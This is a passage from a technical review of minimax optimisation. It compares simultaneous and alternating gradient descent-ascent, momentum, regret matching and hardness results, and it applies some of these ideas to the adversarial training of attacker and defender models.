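Simultaneous:   1 + η²σ² (1 + β) / (2 (1 - β)³)
Alternating:    1 + η²σ² β / (1 - β)³
```

The alternating factor is below 1 exactly when β is negative. The simultaneous factor stays above 1 for every β above −1, because negative momentum can weaken the outward drift of simultaneous steps but never cancel it. Zhang and Yu show that if the parties use different values of β, at least one must be negative.

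How fast the modified methods converge depends on R, the largest singular value divided by the smallest. All three need a number of steps proportional to R², with different constants. For R = 10, the best rates that Zhang and Yu derive imply the following step counts to cut the error 1,000-fold.

| Method | Steps |
|---|---|
| Extragradient, either order | about 345 |
| Optimistic, alternating | about 690 |
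| Momentum, alternating | about 3,100 |
| Optimistic, simultaneous | about 4,100 |

Extragradient computes two gradients per party in each step, so its work equals that of the alternating optimistic method. It reaches this rate only in the limit of tiny real steps and enormous trial steps. The momentum figure is for one party with β = −0.5 and the other with no momentum, and the simultaneous optimistic figure is for the standard version. Shugart and Altschuler's forward-and-backward steps do better than all of these when the step sizes also vary from pair to pair, because the number of steps they need is proportional to R instead of R². Shugart and Altschuler prove that no method that builds its steps from past gradients can improve on that rate in the worst case.

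### Adding own curvature

In the game f = 0.5x² + 10xy − 0.5y², with its coupling of 10, Sim-GDA is the damped Jacobi method and Alt-GDA is successive over-relaxation, with η as the relaxation factor ω. Their convergence limits follow from these matrices:

```
Simultaneous:   [ 1 - η     -10η  ]
                [ 10η       1 - η ]

Alternating:    [ 1 - η          -10η            ]
                [ 10η(1 - η)     1 - η - 100η²   ]
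```

The update matrix for simultaneous steps has determinant (1 − η)² + 100η² = 1 − 2η + 101η². Its eigenvalues are a complex conjugate pair whose product is the determinant, so the determinant equals the squared spectral radius. The spectral radius is below 1 exactly when η is below 2/101, and it is smallest at η = 1/101.

The determinant of the alternating update is (1 − η)² because the coupling terms cancel. When x moves and y is fixed, the coupling shears the plane, which preserves area, and the same holds when y moves and x is fixed. As long as the eigenvalues are complex, the spectral radius is therefore 1 − η, the same as without coupling.

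The coupling still enters through the trace, which is 2(1 − η) − 100η². The eigenvalues are complex while 100η² < 4(1 − η), which holds up to η ≈ 0.181, where they merge into a repeated eigenvalue of about −0.819. Beyond that they are real and move apart quickly. One reaches −1 at η = 2/11, or about 0.1818, and at η = 0.19 the spectral radius is already 1.57.

With a spectral radius of 0.819, a 1,000-fold reduction should take about 35 steps. From (1, 0) it takes 61, because a repeated eigenvalue usually adds a factor that grows in proportion to the number of steps. A step size of 0.17 has a slightly larger radius, 0.83, but achieves the same reduction within 47 steps from any starting point. The step size with the smallest radius is therefore neither the safest choice nor the fastest for this accuracy.

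If both parties have own curvature a and the coupling is b, the same calculation limits the step size to 2a/(a² + b²) for simultaneous updates and 2/(a + b) for alternating ones. Alternation therefore allows longer steps exactly when the coupling is stronger than the own curvature. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, simultaneous updates converge for steps up to 1.6, and alternating updates only up to about 1.33. This difference matters little if the step size is tuned, because alternating updates then converge faster in that game, with a best spectral radius of about 0.06 compared with 0.45 for simultaneous updates. But a comparison at one fixed step size can favour either schedule.

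Gradient steps can converge even when only one party has curvature. Zhang and colleagues plot the game f = 10xy − y², in which only y has curvature. Simultaneous steps converge for η below 0.02, with a spectral radius of 0.995 at best, while alternating steps reach 0.8 at η = 0.18. The coupling turns error in x into error in y, which y's curvature then shrinks. Zhang and colleagues prove local convergence for both schedules in larger games of this kind, provided that the coupling matrix maps no nonzero direction of x to zero.

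### Order κ² against order κ

The two-number calculation carries over to larger strongly convex-strongly concave games. Let μ be the smallest own curvature and L the largest curvature or coupling, so that κ = L/μ. Near the equilibrium, Zhang and colleagues obtain these bounds on the spectral radius:

```
Sim-GDA, with η = μ/(2L²):   below 1 - 1/(4κ²)
Alt-GDA, with η = 1/(2L):    at most 1 - 1/(2κ)
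```

For κ = 100, reducing the error 1,000-fold takes up to about 276,000 simultaneous steps or 1,400 alternating ones. Alternating updates need fewer steps because they can use a larger step size η. A simultaneous step moves the players toward equilibrium by an amount proportional to ημ, but rotation pushes them away by an amount proportional to η²L². The inward movement exceeds the outward push only if η is of order μ/L², and each step then removes only about 1/κ² of the error. With alternation, rotation doesn't cause this outward push, so η can safely be of order 1/L, and each step removes about 1/κ of the error.

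Zhang and colleagues conclude that strong coupling does not worsen Alt-GDA's worst-case local convergence rate. Their guarantee is the same as for a game in which the two players don't interact.

These results are local unless the loss is quadratic. Lee, Cho and Yun (2024), in *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization*, prove bounds that hold from any starting point. They also replace κ with three numbers. κx and κy are each party's largest own curvature divided by its smallest, and κxy is the coupling divided by the geometric mean of the two smallest own curvatures. The number of steps needed to bring the squared distance below ε is proportional to log(1/ε) times the following:

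| Method | Order of steps | If all three numbers equal κ |
|---|---|---|
| Sim-GDA | κx + κy + κxy² | κ² |
| Alt-GDA (upper bound) | κx + κy + κxy(√κx + √κy) | κ^1.5 |
| Alex-GDA | κx + κy + κxy | κ |

For Sim-GDA and Alex-GDA, Lee and colleagues also prove matching lower bounds, so those worst-case rates can't be improved. In the game with coupling 10, κx and κy are 1 and κxy is 10, so the three expressions equal 102, 22 and 12.

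Splitting κ also shows that the update order hardly matters when κxy² is no larger than κx + κy. The coupling terms then do not change the order of either bound, and both schedules behave much like ordinary gradient descent. Alternation helps more as the coupling grows relative to each player's own curvature.

Alex-GDA, short for alternating-extrapolation GDA, is Lee and colleagues' own method. Each party computes its gradient at a point beyond the opponent's latest position:

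```
x_new   = x - η grad_x f(x, y_ahead)
x_ahead = x + p (x_new - x)
y_new   = y + η grad_y f(x_ahead, y)
y_ahead = y + q (y_new - y)
```

Setting p = 0 and q = 1 gives Sim-GDA, and setting both to 1 gives Alt-GDA. Values above 1 make each party respond to where the other is heading. Lee and colleagues prove that, on a bilinear game, the method converges for some step size if and only if p + q > 2. On f = xy with a small step size η, the squared spectral radius is about 1 + η²(2 − p − q). Sim-GDA, with p + q = 1, therefore spirals outward, while Alt-GDA, with p + q = 2, circles. When p + q > 2, the method spirals inward.

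Lee and colleagues also ran tuned versions of many methods on random quadratic games with 100 parameters per party. The table gives the average number of gradient computations in two of their five settings. The first has κx = κy = 10 and κxy = 10, and the second has κx = κy = 100 and κxy = 200. The target accuracy differs between the columns, so counts can be compared only within a column.

| Method | Weaker coupling | Stronger coupling |
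|---|---|---|
| Sim-GDA | 1,974 | 416,823 |
| Alt-GDA | 106 | 777 |
| Alt-GDA with momentum | 79 | 149 |
| Extragradient, simultaneous | 134 | 348 |
| Extragradient, alternating | 140 | 364 |
| Optimistic, simultaneous | 133 | 338 |
| Optimistic, alternating | 90 | 162 |
| Alex-GDA | 63 | 135 |

Alternation greatly improves plain GDA and roughly halves the number of gradients the optimistic method needs in the harder game. It slightly slows extragradient, which needed more gradients with alternating updates than with simultaneous ones in four of the five settings. This fits extragradient's unusual place in Zhang and Yu's theory. Plain Alt-GDA beats extragradient and the simultaneous optimistic method in the first column, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' quadratic tests, but it is slower than both in the second. Alternation therefore can't fully replace these methods when the coupling is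 very strong.

### Momentum and negative steps since 2025

Momentum can help simultaneous updates too when each player's objective is curved in its own variables. Feng, Fujii and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous-Time Analysis of Heavy Ball Momentum in Min-Max Games*, approximate the discrete steps with differential equations and study them near an equilibrium where the coupling between players dominates. In their model, the largest step at which simultaneous updates converge is proportional to (1 − β)²/(1 + β), where β is the momentum coefficient, so more negative momentum permits longer steps. When steps are very short, the best momentum is positive, because the outward drift is negligible and momentum mainly lengthens each move.

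In the game with coupling 10, momentum of β = −0.5 raises the step-size limit for simultaneous updates from about 0.02 to about 0.08 and lowers the best spectral radius from 0.995 to 0.985. Reducing the distance to equilibrium 1,000-fold then takes around 450 steps instead of 1,390, which is still several times as many as Alt-GDA needs without momentum.

Feng and colleagues also compare the two update orders at the same step size and momentum. To a first approximation, alternation increases the exponential rate of convergence by ησ²/(1 − β)², where σ is a singular value of the coupling. This requires the step size and each player's own curvature to be small, and they give an example where the advantage disappears otherwise. It also disappears in the two-number game with weak coupling and long steps. Their analysis assumes exact gradients, whereas real training estimates gradients from samples.

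*Negative Momentum for Convex-Concave Optimization* (Shugart, Wang and Altschuler, 2026) gives the strongest result for momentum so far, a global convergence guarantee. It proves that alternating updates with β = −0.5 and η = 1/(5L), where L bounds how fast the whole gradient can change, need only order κ steps in any strongly convex-strongly concave game. After T rounds, the squared distance from the equilibrium is at most 6(1 − μ/(5L))^T times its starting value. Simultaneous updates with negative momentum need at least order κ^1.5 steps in the worst case, according to an earlier lower bound the paper cites. The update order therefore changes the exponent of κ even when both schedules use momentum and converge.

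The same settings also work when the loss has no curvature in either player's own variable, as long as it is smooth, convex in x and concave in y, but the guarantee is weaker. The average squared gradient over the first T rounds is at most 300L²D²/T, where D is the starting distance. So the run visits points with small gradients, though the last point may not be one of them. The result doesn't require averaging the parameters. On f = xy, a step of 0.2 with this momentum shrinks the distance by about 0.6 percent per round, whereas plain Alt-GDA would circle forever.

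Alternating methods are hard to analyse outside quadratic games because the distance to the equilibrium can rise during a round even when the run is converging. Shugart and colleagues instead track a weighted combination of each party's position, gradient and last move, and prove that it falls in every full round. They found the weights with the help of a numerical search and then checked the proof symbolically. The proof relies on inequalities at points the run never visits, such as the old x paired with the new y. Without them, it would not distinguish the minimising party from the maximising party, a difference that alternation makes use of.

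The guarantee is conservative for easy games. In the game with coupling 10, it ensures a 1,000-fold reduction within about 780 rounds, while plain Alt-GDA with a well-chosen step needs fewer than 50. Alex-GDA also already had a guarantee of order κ rounds from any start in strongly curved games. The negative-momentum result adds a proof of convergence for all smooth convex-concave games, in the stronger last-iterate form. Lee and colleagues had only conjectured convergence in these games for their method.

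Shugart and Altschuler's negative step sizes also reach order κ, but the schedule that is optimal for bilinear games, where gradients are linear, doesn't converge on general convex-concave games. Their replacement randomly picks one party to step backward and then forward by the same amount. The other party takes one forward step and then waits, so each pair of steps still includes some ordinary forward movement.

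For plain Alt-GDA, the local rate of κ and the global bound of κ^1.5 still don't match. Zhang and colleagues narrowed the gap for losses of the form f(x) + xᵀBy − g(y), using a computer-aided analysis that gave global bounds proportional to κ. For general losses, Lee and colleagues conjecture that some non-quadratic game needs more than order κ steps. Their numerical estimate of the worst case grew roughly as κ^1.4, though the technique can overestimate the true number of steps.

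## Proofs about averaged play in matrix games

In a matrix game, each party's strategy is a set of probabilities over a finite list of moves. The expected loss is f(x, y) = yᵀAx, where the matrix A holds the loss for every pair of moves. The game is bilinear, but unlike in f = xy, neither party can drift arbitrarily far from the equilibrium, because probabilities stay between 0 and 1. Most proofs about update order in these games concern the average of each party's strategies over the run.

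The game of Matching Pennies shows why averaging helps. The defender and attacker each pick heads or tails, and the loss is 1 if the picks match and −1 if they differ. If the defender picks heads with probability ½ + p and the attacker with probability ½ + q, the expected loss is 4pq, which is f = xy up to a constant factor. With a step size of 0.5 and a start at p = 0.25 and q = 0, Alt-GDA follows the same six-round loop as in f = xy, at a quarter of the size. Over each full loop, both probabilities average exactly ½, the equilibrium. Only an unfinished last loop can move the average away from ½, so the error after T rounds is at most proportional to 1/T.

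### How low regret leads to an equilibrium

The duality gap measures how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium:

gap(x, y) = max over y′ of f(x, y′) − min over x′ of f(x′, y)

The first term is the loss of x against the best possible attacker, and the second is the loss of the best possible defender against y. The gap is zero exactly when x and y form an equilibrium. In Matching Pennies the gap equals 2|p| + 2|q|, so it is 0.5 or 1 at every point of the loop above and zero for the loop's average.

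A party's regret is how much worse it did over the run than it would have done with the best single strategy, chosen in hindsight, against the same opponents:

```
Defender's regret:   Σ f(x_t, y_t)  -  min over x of Σ f(x, y_t)
Attacker's regret:   max over y of Σ f(x_t, y)  -  Σ f(x_t, y_t)
```

When we add the two players' regrets, the losses from actual play cancel. Because f is linear in each strategy, Σ f(x_t, y) equals T times the loss of the average defender against y, and the same holds for the average attacker. The sum of the regrets is therefore T times the duality gap of the average strategies. Total regret of order √T gives a gap of order 1/√T, and bounded total regret gives a gap of order 1/T.

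Under alternating updates, the two parties' losses no longer cancel. Each strategy faces two opposing strategies, one from before the other party's update and one from after it. Ordinary regret counts only one of these, while alternating regret counts both. Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* that the two alternating regrets sum to 2T times the gap, apart from a term no larger than the difference between the highest and lowest entries of A.

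Low alternating regret is easier to achieve than low ordinary regret, because a party already knows one of the two opposing strategies when it chooses its own. Against an arbitrary opponent, no method can guarantee ordinary regret below order √T. *Optimal Alternating Regret for Online Learning and Games* (Tao and Zheng, 2026) gives a method whose alternating regret never exceeds 8 log d, where d is the number of moves and each loss lies between −1 and 1. With 100 moves, the bound is about 37, regardless of the length of the run. The method modifies Hedge, which gives each move a weight that shrinks exponentially with its accumulated loss. The modified version also shifts probability away from moves that did badly against the opponent's latest strategy. If both parties use it and alternate, the gap of their average strategies is of order (log d)/T.

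### Alt-GDA with probabilities

In a matrix game, a gradient step can produce negative probabilities or probabilities that don't sum to 1, so each party follows its step with a projection to the nearest valid strategy. With projection and a step size proportional to 1/√T, the averages of Sim-GDA have a gap of order 1/√T.

*On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* proves that Alt-GDA converges at the faster rate of 1/T in two cases. In the first, the game has an equilibrium that gives every move positive probability, and the step size is at most the smallest of those probabilities divided by the largest singular value of A. In the second, the equilibrium may leave some moves unused, but the run must start close to it.

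The proof for the first case uses the quantity that Alt-GDA keeps constant in f = xy, now measured from the equilibrium (x*, y*):

‖x − x*‖² + ‖y − y*‖² − η(y − y*)ᵀA(x − x*)

This energy stays constant while every probability is positive, and it falls when the run hits the edge of the valid set and is projected back. In rock-paper-scissors, the run hits the edge for a while, losing energy, and then settles into a loop that doesn't touch the edge. The gap of the average falls slowly before the run settles into the loop and in proportion to 1/T afterward. If the equilibrium leaves some moves unused, the energy can rise in some rounds, and this argument fails.

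For all other games and starting points, the 2025 evidence was numerical. The paper computed the worst possible gap for runs of 5 to 50 rounds, over all bilinear games with payoffs and strategy sets of bounded size. With a tuned step size, the worst-case gap approached a 1/T rate for Alt-GDA and followed 1/√T for Sim-GDA. The paper also ran both methods on random matrix games with up to 60 × 120 moves, using a fixed step size of 0.01 for a million rounds. The gap of Alt-GDA's averages fell as 1/T, while Sim-GDA failed to converge.

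Nan, Kroer and colleagues (2026), in *AltGDA Achieves Global O(1/T) Ergodic Convergence in Matrix Games*, have since proved the 1/T rate for every finite matrix game and every starting point, and checked the proof by computer. The guarantee is:

gap of the averages ≤ 15/(2ηT), for any step size η up to δ/(2√2 L)

Here L is the largest singular value of A, and δ measures how clearly a particular equilibrium separates the moves it uses from those it doesn't. It equals the smallest probability of any used move or 1/L times the smallest disadvantage of any unused move, whichever is smaller. In rock-paper-scissors, δ is 1/3 and L is √3, so the step size can be at most about 0.068. The theorem then guarantees a gap below 0.01 after about 11,000 rounds.

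The Alt-GDA guarantee is weak when δ is small. At the largest allowed step size, it is about 21L/(δT), while a textbook bound for Sim-GDA is about 2.8L/√T for any δ. The Alt-GDA guarantee is therefore better only after about 56/δ² rounds, which is at least 56 million if some move has probability 1/1000 in an equilibrium. Actual runs may do much better than either bound. The computed worst cases cover all games at once, so they suggest a 1/T bound that doesn't depend on δ, but the theorem doesn't establish this. The evidence that Sim-GDA can't beat 1/√T in the worst case is also numerical.

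These results all concern averaged play. Nan and colleagues also give a game with two moves per player in which the gap of Alt-GDA's last iterate stays away from zero at every step size.

Nan and Kroer (2026), in *Logarithmic Regret for Alternating Mirror Descent*, prove a similar result for a family of methods that includes ordinary Hedge. If both parties alternate with a step size of order 1/log T, their total regret is of order log T, so the gap is of order (log T)/T. The theorem's assumptions don't involve the equilibrium, so it needs no constant like δ, but both parties must use the method. Tao and Zheng note that ordinary Hedge can't keep its alternating regret below order T^(1/3) against an arbitrary opponent.

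Nan and Kroer's proof also relies on an energy. If the parties moved continuously instead of in steps, the energy would stay constant and total regret would be bounded. Alternating steps nearly preserve a corrected energy, which is the original plus a series of terms in powers of η. For f = xy, the level sets of the original energy x² + y² are circles, and the first correction turns them into the ellipses that Alt-GDA follows.

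### Regret matching

Many practical game solvers use regret matching instead of gradient steps. For each move, a player keeps a running total of how much better that move would have done than the strategy it played. It then plays each move that has a positive total with probability proportional to that total. A variant called regret matching+ resets negative totals to zero after every round. In games with many decision points, such as poker, counterfactual regret minimisation runs a separate regret-matching learner at each one.

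Alternating updates have long been standard in this field, including in the poker programs Cepheus and Libratus. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?*, measured how much alternation helps regret matching+. They ran 20,000 rounds on 47 matrix games and 10,000 on liar's dice and two simplified poker games, Kuhn and Leduc. Their averages give later rounds more weight.

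| Game | Simultaneous gap divided by alternating gap |
|---|---|
| 47 matrix games (median) | 41 |
| Kuhn poker | 119 |
| Leduc poker | 321 |
| Liar's dice, 8,177 positions | 8 |
| Liar's dice, 51,176 positions | 5.1 |
| Liar's dice, 294,877 positions | 3.1 |

Alternation helped in all three kinds of game. However, its advantage in liar's dice shrank as the game grew, so the large ratios may not hold for much bigger problems.

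Part of the speedup comes from an extra term in the regret calculation. If we score the first party's new strategy against the opponent's strategy it has just responded to, the gap equals the sum of the two regrets minus an improvement term, divided by the number of rounds (or by the total weight, if later rounds count more). The improvement term is the total amount by which each new strategy outperforms the previous one against the same opponent strategy, and it is never negative with regret matching+. In the matrix games, lower regrets accounted for a median of 60 percent of the speedup on a log scale, and the improvement term accounted for the rest.

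A common explanation is that alternation works like an optimistic method, which uses the opponent's latest behaviour as a forecast. Li and Huang tested this by showing the second party its opponent's new strategy but using it only as a one-off forecast, without adding it to the running totals. The gap was a median of 33 times larger than with alternation. New information helped when it was added to the totals, but even a little old information did harm. When just 1 percent of what the second party used was out of date, the median gap was 2.6 times as large.

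Forecasting and alternation can still work well together. Compared with simultaneous regret matching+, alternation alone reduced the gap by a median factor of about 40, forecasting alone by about 260, and both together by about 8,000.

It is not known whether plain alternating regret matching+ has a 1/T guarantee. Nguyen and colleagues prove that rate for two modified versions. One, half-prediction regret matching+, adds half of the latest round's regrets to the totals as a forecast when it chooses a strategy. Its last iterate also converges to a single equilibrium in every finite matrix game when updates alternate.

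With simultaneous updates, the same method can fail. Nguyen and colleagues gave both parties in rock-paper-scissors a fourth move that is always worse than the other three. Both runs start with equal probabilities on all four moves. The alternating run converges to the equilibrium, while the simultaneous run's gap eventually stays above any value below 1/√3 (about 0.58). In the simultaneous run, the two parties' probabilities remain identical, so they can never take turns correcting for each other's errors. The example is artificial, but it proves that update order alone can decide whether the last iterate converges.

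### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, each party picks the single move that would have done best against the opponent's entire history. Alternating updates don't make it converge at a faster rate. Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025) prove in *Optimism Without Regularization* that on Matching Pennies, alternating fictitious play has regret of at least order √T from nearly all the starting points they consider. The gap of its averaged play therefore shrinks no faster than 1/√T, a rate that simultaneous fictitious play already achieves in games with two moves per party.

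An optimistic version, which counts the opponent's latest move twice, has bounded regret in two-move games with a single equilibrium that uses both moves. In 10,000-round tests that included a 15-move version of rock-paper-scissors, regret grew roughly as the square root of the number of rounds for the simultaneous and alternating versions and stayed bounded for the optimistic one.

Fictitious play differs from Alt-GDA and Hedge in step size. It is the limit of Hedge as the step size goes to infinity, whereas the positive results for alternation require small steps. Regret matching+ has no step size to choose, but as its regret totals grow, each round changes their proportions less.

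### What to average when the parties are models

To apply these theorems to trained models, we have to treat each possible model as a move. A strategy is then a probability distribution over models, and the average strategy is a mixture of saved checkpoints. To use this mixture, a developer would randomly pick a saved defender for each conversation, or a saved attacker for each attack.

Averaging the checkpoints' weights doesn't give this mixture, because the loss isn't linear in a network's weights. For example, a network that multiplies its input by w₁w₂ computes the same function with weights (1, 1) as with (−1, −1), but with their average, (0, 0), it always outputs zero. The final checkpoint can't replace the mixture either, because it may be anywhere on the loop.

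Ordinary training also differs from the procedures in the theorems, since it changes the weights of one model instead of the probabilities assigned to many models. The theorems would apply directly to a fixed collection of saved attackers and defenders. A developer could measure the loss for every pair, use the results as the matrix A and run Alt-GDA to find a good mixture. The guarantee would cover only the attackers in the collection.

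For games that aren't zero-sum, which are common with language models, Tao and Zheng prove a weaker result. Their alternating method leads to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a distribution over pairs of strategies from which neither party gains by committing to one fixed strategy in advance. For saved models, this means no attacker in the game does much better against the mixture of defenders than the attackers did on average during the run, though that average may be high.

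A mixture also protects less well against an attacker who can retry. In Matching Pennies, every attack succeeds half the time against the equilibrium defender. If the developer draws a new defender for each attempt, an attacker with five attempts succeeds at least once about 97 percent of the time. Assigning each user a single defender avoids the repeated draws but gives the user time to work out which defender it is.

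## What theory can say once the parties are neural networks

When the attacker and defender are neural networks, the loss is usually neither convex in the defender's weights nor concave in the attacker's, so the guarantees for strongly curved and matrix games no longer cover the whole run. The spectral radius still predicts how a run behaves near a resting point, but not whether it gets that close. Some games also have no good resting point.

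### Close to a fixed point

A fixed point is a pair of parameters that the update leaves unchanged, which for gradient steps means that both gradients are zero. Write z for the pair (x, y) and z* for the fixed point. For a smooth update,

z_new − z* = J(z − z*) + remainder

where J is the matrix of the update's derivatives at z*, and the remainder is at most a constant times the squared distance from z*. If the spectral radius of J is below 1, the linear part shrinks the distance, measured in a suitable norm, by a fixed fraction at every step. Close enough to z*, the remainder is smaller than that reduction, so the run converges. This is why the local κ rates for GDA don't require a quadratic loss.

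If the radius at a fixed point is above 1, almost every run moves away from that point. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) restates a theorem of Daskalakis and Panageas that, with short enough simultaneous steps, the starting points from which GDA converges to such a fixed point have zero total volume.

Further from an equilibrium, J changes as the parameters move, so no single matrix describes the run. A party's own curvature can be negative, and there may be no equilibrium. Nobody knows in advance how close to an equilibrium the parameters must be for the local analysis to hold.

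That last distance can depend on the update order. Grimmer, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Limiting Behaviors of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization via Continuous-Time Systems*, study the game

f(x, y) = 10x² − x⁴ + αxy − 10y² + y⁴

At the origin, each party's loss has a curvature of 20 in its own parameter. With α = 125 and steps of 0.002, the spectral radius there is 0.992 for simultaneous updates and 0.96 for alternating ones, so both converge from nearby starting points. Simultaneous updates reach the origin from (0.5, 0.5) but spiral outward without limit from (1, 1), while alternating updates converge from both. The fourth-power terms weaken the pull towards the origin as the distance grows, and simultaneous updates need a stronger pull to converge because they also push outward.

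### A solution that is not a Nash equilibrium

In the game f = −0.25x² + 2xy − 0.15y², the loss has curvature −0.5 in the defender's variable x. The origin is not a Nash equilibrium, because while the attacker stays at y = 0, the defender can lower the loss by moving in either direction. But an attacker who can respond to x will choose y = 2x/0.3, which makes the loss about 6.4x². A defender who expects this response should choose x = 0, so the origin is the minimax solution.

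Jin and colleagues argue that this is the appropriate goal for adversarial training, where the trainer commits to a classifier and the attacker then looks for its weaknesses. (In a GAN, they have the generator commit first, so x and y swap roles.) They define a local minimax point as a pair (x*, y*) where y* is a local maximum for the attacker, and x* locally minimises the highest loss the attacker can reach by small moves. When the attacker's curvature matrix f_yy is negative definite, a point with zero gradients qualifies if

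f_xx − f_xy (f_yy)⁻¹ f_yx

is positive definite. In the example this is −0.5 + 4/0.3, or about 12.8. The defender gains a little by leaving the origin, but the attacker's reply costs it far more.

Gradient steps of equal size never find this solution. The determinants of the two update matrices are:

```
Simultaneous:   1 + 0.2η + 3.85η²
Alternating:    1 + 0.2η - 0.15η²
```

The updates cannot converge when the determinant is above 1, as it is for simultaneous steps of any size and for alternating steps below 4/3. Alternating steps of 4/3 or more also fail to converge, because one eigenvalue is below −1 for alternating steps from about 1.03 upward.

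A faster attacker changes the result. In the table, τ is the attacker's learning rate divided by the defender's, and η is the defender's step size.

| τ | Simultaneous updates converge for η | Alternating updates converge for η |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | never |
| 1.5 | never | between 0.22 and 0.81 |
| 2 | below 0.013 | below 0.68 |
| 5 | below 0.052 | below 0.39 |
| 10 | below 0.065 | below 0.26 |

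With small steps, both update orders need a ratio τ above 5/3. Alternating updates can use a slightly lower ratio, but only with large steps.

### Why relative speed can matter more than order

As the steps shrink, both schedules follow the same differential equation:

```
dx/dt = - grad_x f(x, y)
dy/dt = τ grad_y f(x, y)
```

Using the opponent's latest update changes a party's step only by order η², which becomes negligible relative to the step as η shrinks. In this equation, the defender's error on its own grows at a rate of 0.5, and the attacker's shrinks at a rate of 0.3τ. The coupling is strong enough to keep mixing the two errors, so the run converges when 0.3τ exceeds 0.5, which gives the threshold of τ = 5/3.

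Relative speed can determine which party wins. Jin and colleagues use f = sin(x + y) as an example of a game without even a local Nash equilibrium. The loss has the same curvature in x as in y, so wherever one party is at its best, the other is at its worst. The two gradients are also equal, so with simultaneous steps of equal size, x falls by as much as y rises, and the loss stays constant while both parameters drift forever. A faster attacker drives the loss to its maximum of 1, and a faster defender drives it to −1. Alternating updates at equal speeds also move the loss, but only through the η² effect. With steps of 0.01, a 2 percent difference in speed has a larger effect than the order of updates.

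Jin and colleagues prove that as the ratio goes to infinity, the stable fixed points of GDA become exactly the strict local minimax points, except where f_yy is singular. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (Fiez and Ratliff, 2020) proves that a finite ratio is enough. Each strict local minimax point has a threshold τ* above which GDA converges to it from nearby, given small enough steps. Any other fixed point that is stable at equal speeds becomes unstable above some finite ratio, provided f_yy and the matrix in the test above are both invertible there.

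The second half of that result matters because training can converge to a point that solves the wrong problem. For f = x² + 2xy + 0.5y², a rescaled piece of an example by Fiez and Ratliff, both schedules converge to the origin with equal steps below 0.5. But when x is 0, the loss is 0.5y², so y = 0 is the attacker's worst possible choice, and any small move by the attacker would raise the loss. An engineer would see a converged run with a low loss and no sign of the better attacks nearby. Equal-speed training has solved the reverse problem, in which the attacker commits first and the defender responds. For small steps, the origin becomes unstable once the attacker is more than twice as fast as the defender.

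Updating the attacker more often has a similar effect to raising its learning rate. Jin and colleagues note that, with small steps, an attacker-to-defender learning-rate ratio of γ is essentially equivalent to taking γ attacker steps for every defender step. Training rounds with two attacker jobs for each defender job, as in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, roughly resemble this arrangement, although the small-step argument doesn't cover whole training jobs. Long blocks of defender updates can be harmful. In the game whose threshold is 5/3, a defender facing a frozen attacker has no best response and diverges to infinity.

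Fiez and Ratliff's threshold is hard to use because computing it requires second derivatives at a solution that training has not yet reached. Neural networks also tend to violate the condition on f_yy. For example, a network that multiplies its input by w₁w₂ computes the same function with weights (1, 1) as with (2, ½). The loss is therefore constant along a curve of weights, which makes the curvature matrix singular at any optimum on that curve. Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2020), in *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games*, find that gradient methods often fail at degenerate minimax points like these.

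No learning-rate ratio helps if the attacker only finds attacks near its current one. Jin and colleagues give the example f = 0.2xy − cos y, where the defender chooses x between −1 and 1 and the attacker chooses y between −2π and 2π. The defender's best choice is x = 0, where y = π and y = −π are equally good attacks and the worst-case loss is 1. If the attacker is at π, gradient steps push the defender to x = −1 while the attacker stays on the same peak, and the training loss falls to about 0.39. An attacker that searched the whole range at x = −1 would find a loss of about 1.65.

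### Guarantees that no schedule can offer

Complexity theory gives strong reasons to doubt that any update schedule can efficiently reach a resting point for every smooth loss. The results below concern a modest goal, an ε-approximate stationary point, where neither party has an allowed move that improves its objective by more than ε to first order. In ordinary minimisation, projected gradient descent finds such a point with order 1/ε² gradient evaluations.

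Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2020) that the two-party version is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems, including finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, that always have a solution but for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. They also proved that any method that uses only the values and gradients of f needs, in the worst case, a number of evaluations exponential in 1/ε or the number of parameters.

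Their proof needs constraints that make the attacker's allowed parameters depend on the defender's. Real attackers and defenders usually have no such link between their weights. The link alone can make a problem hard. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) proves PPAD-hardness even for bilinear losses with constraints of this kind.

Two papers from 2026 removed this restriction. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved PPAD-hardness when every parameter can range freely between 0 and 1. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, then proved that the number of evaluations needed can grow exponentially with the number of parameters, whether or not PPAD problems are hard. This result covers simultaneous and alternating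 updates, every step size and every form of momentum, even with unlimited computation between evaluations. Most recently, *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) addressed two-dimensional problems. A grid search can solve these to moderate accuracy, so they can only be hard when the solution must be accurate to many digits.

Bernasconi and Castiglioni attribute the difficulty to the lack of a quantity that falls at every step, as the loss does in minimisation. These worst-case results about losses built to encode logic circuits rule out a general guarantee, but the losses of real networks may be much easier.

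Even unlimited computation can't help if the game has no good resting point. Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, constructs such a game with one number per party. Each party's loss combines a private term with a zero-sum interaction, and both losses go to infinity as the parameters do. The only point where both gradients vanish is a strict maximum of both losses, so each party would gain by moving away in any direction. Every method must then do one of four things in this game:

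- diverge to infinite loss
- converge to the maximum
- stop where some party still has a nonzero gradient
- keep moving forever within a bounded region

The game isn't zero-sum overall, and neither are many training games between language models. Letcher also constructs a fully zero-sum game in which alternating updates, extragradient, optimistic steps and several other methods almost always stay bounded without converging, if the learning rates are small enough. Both games are artificial, and Letcher leaves open whether large practical games behave this way.

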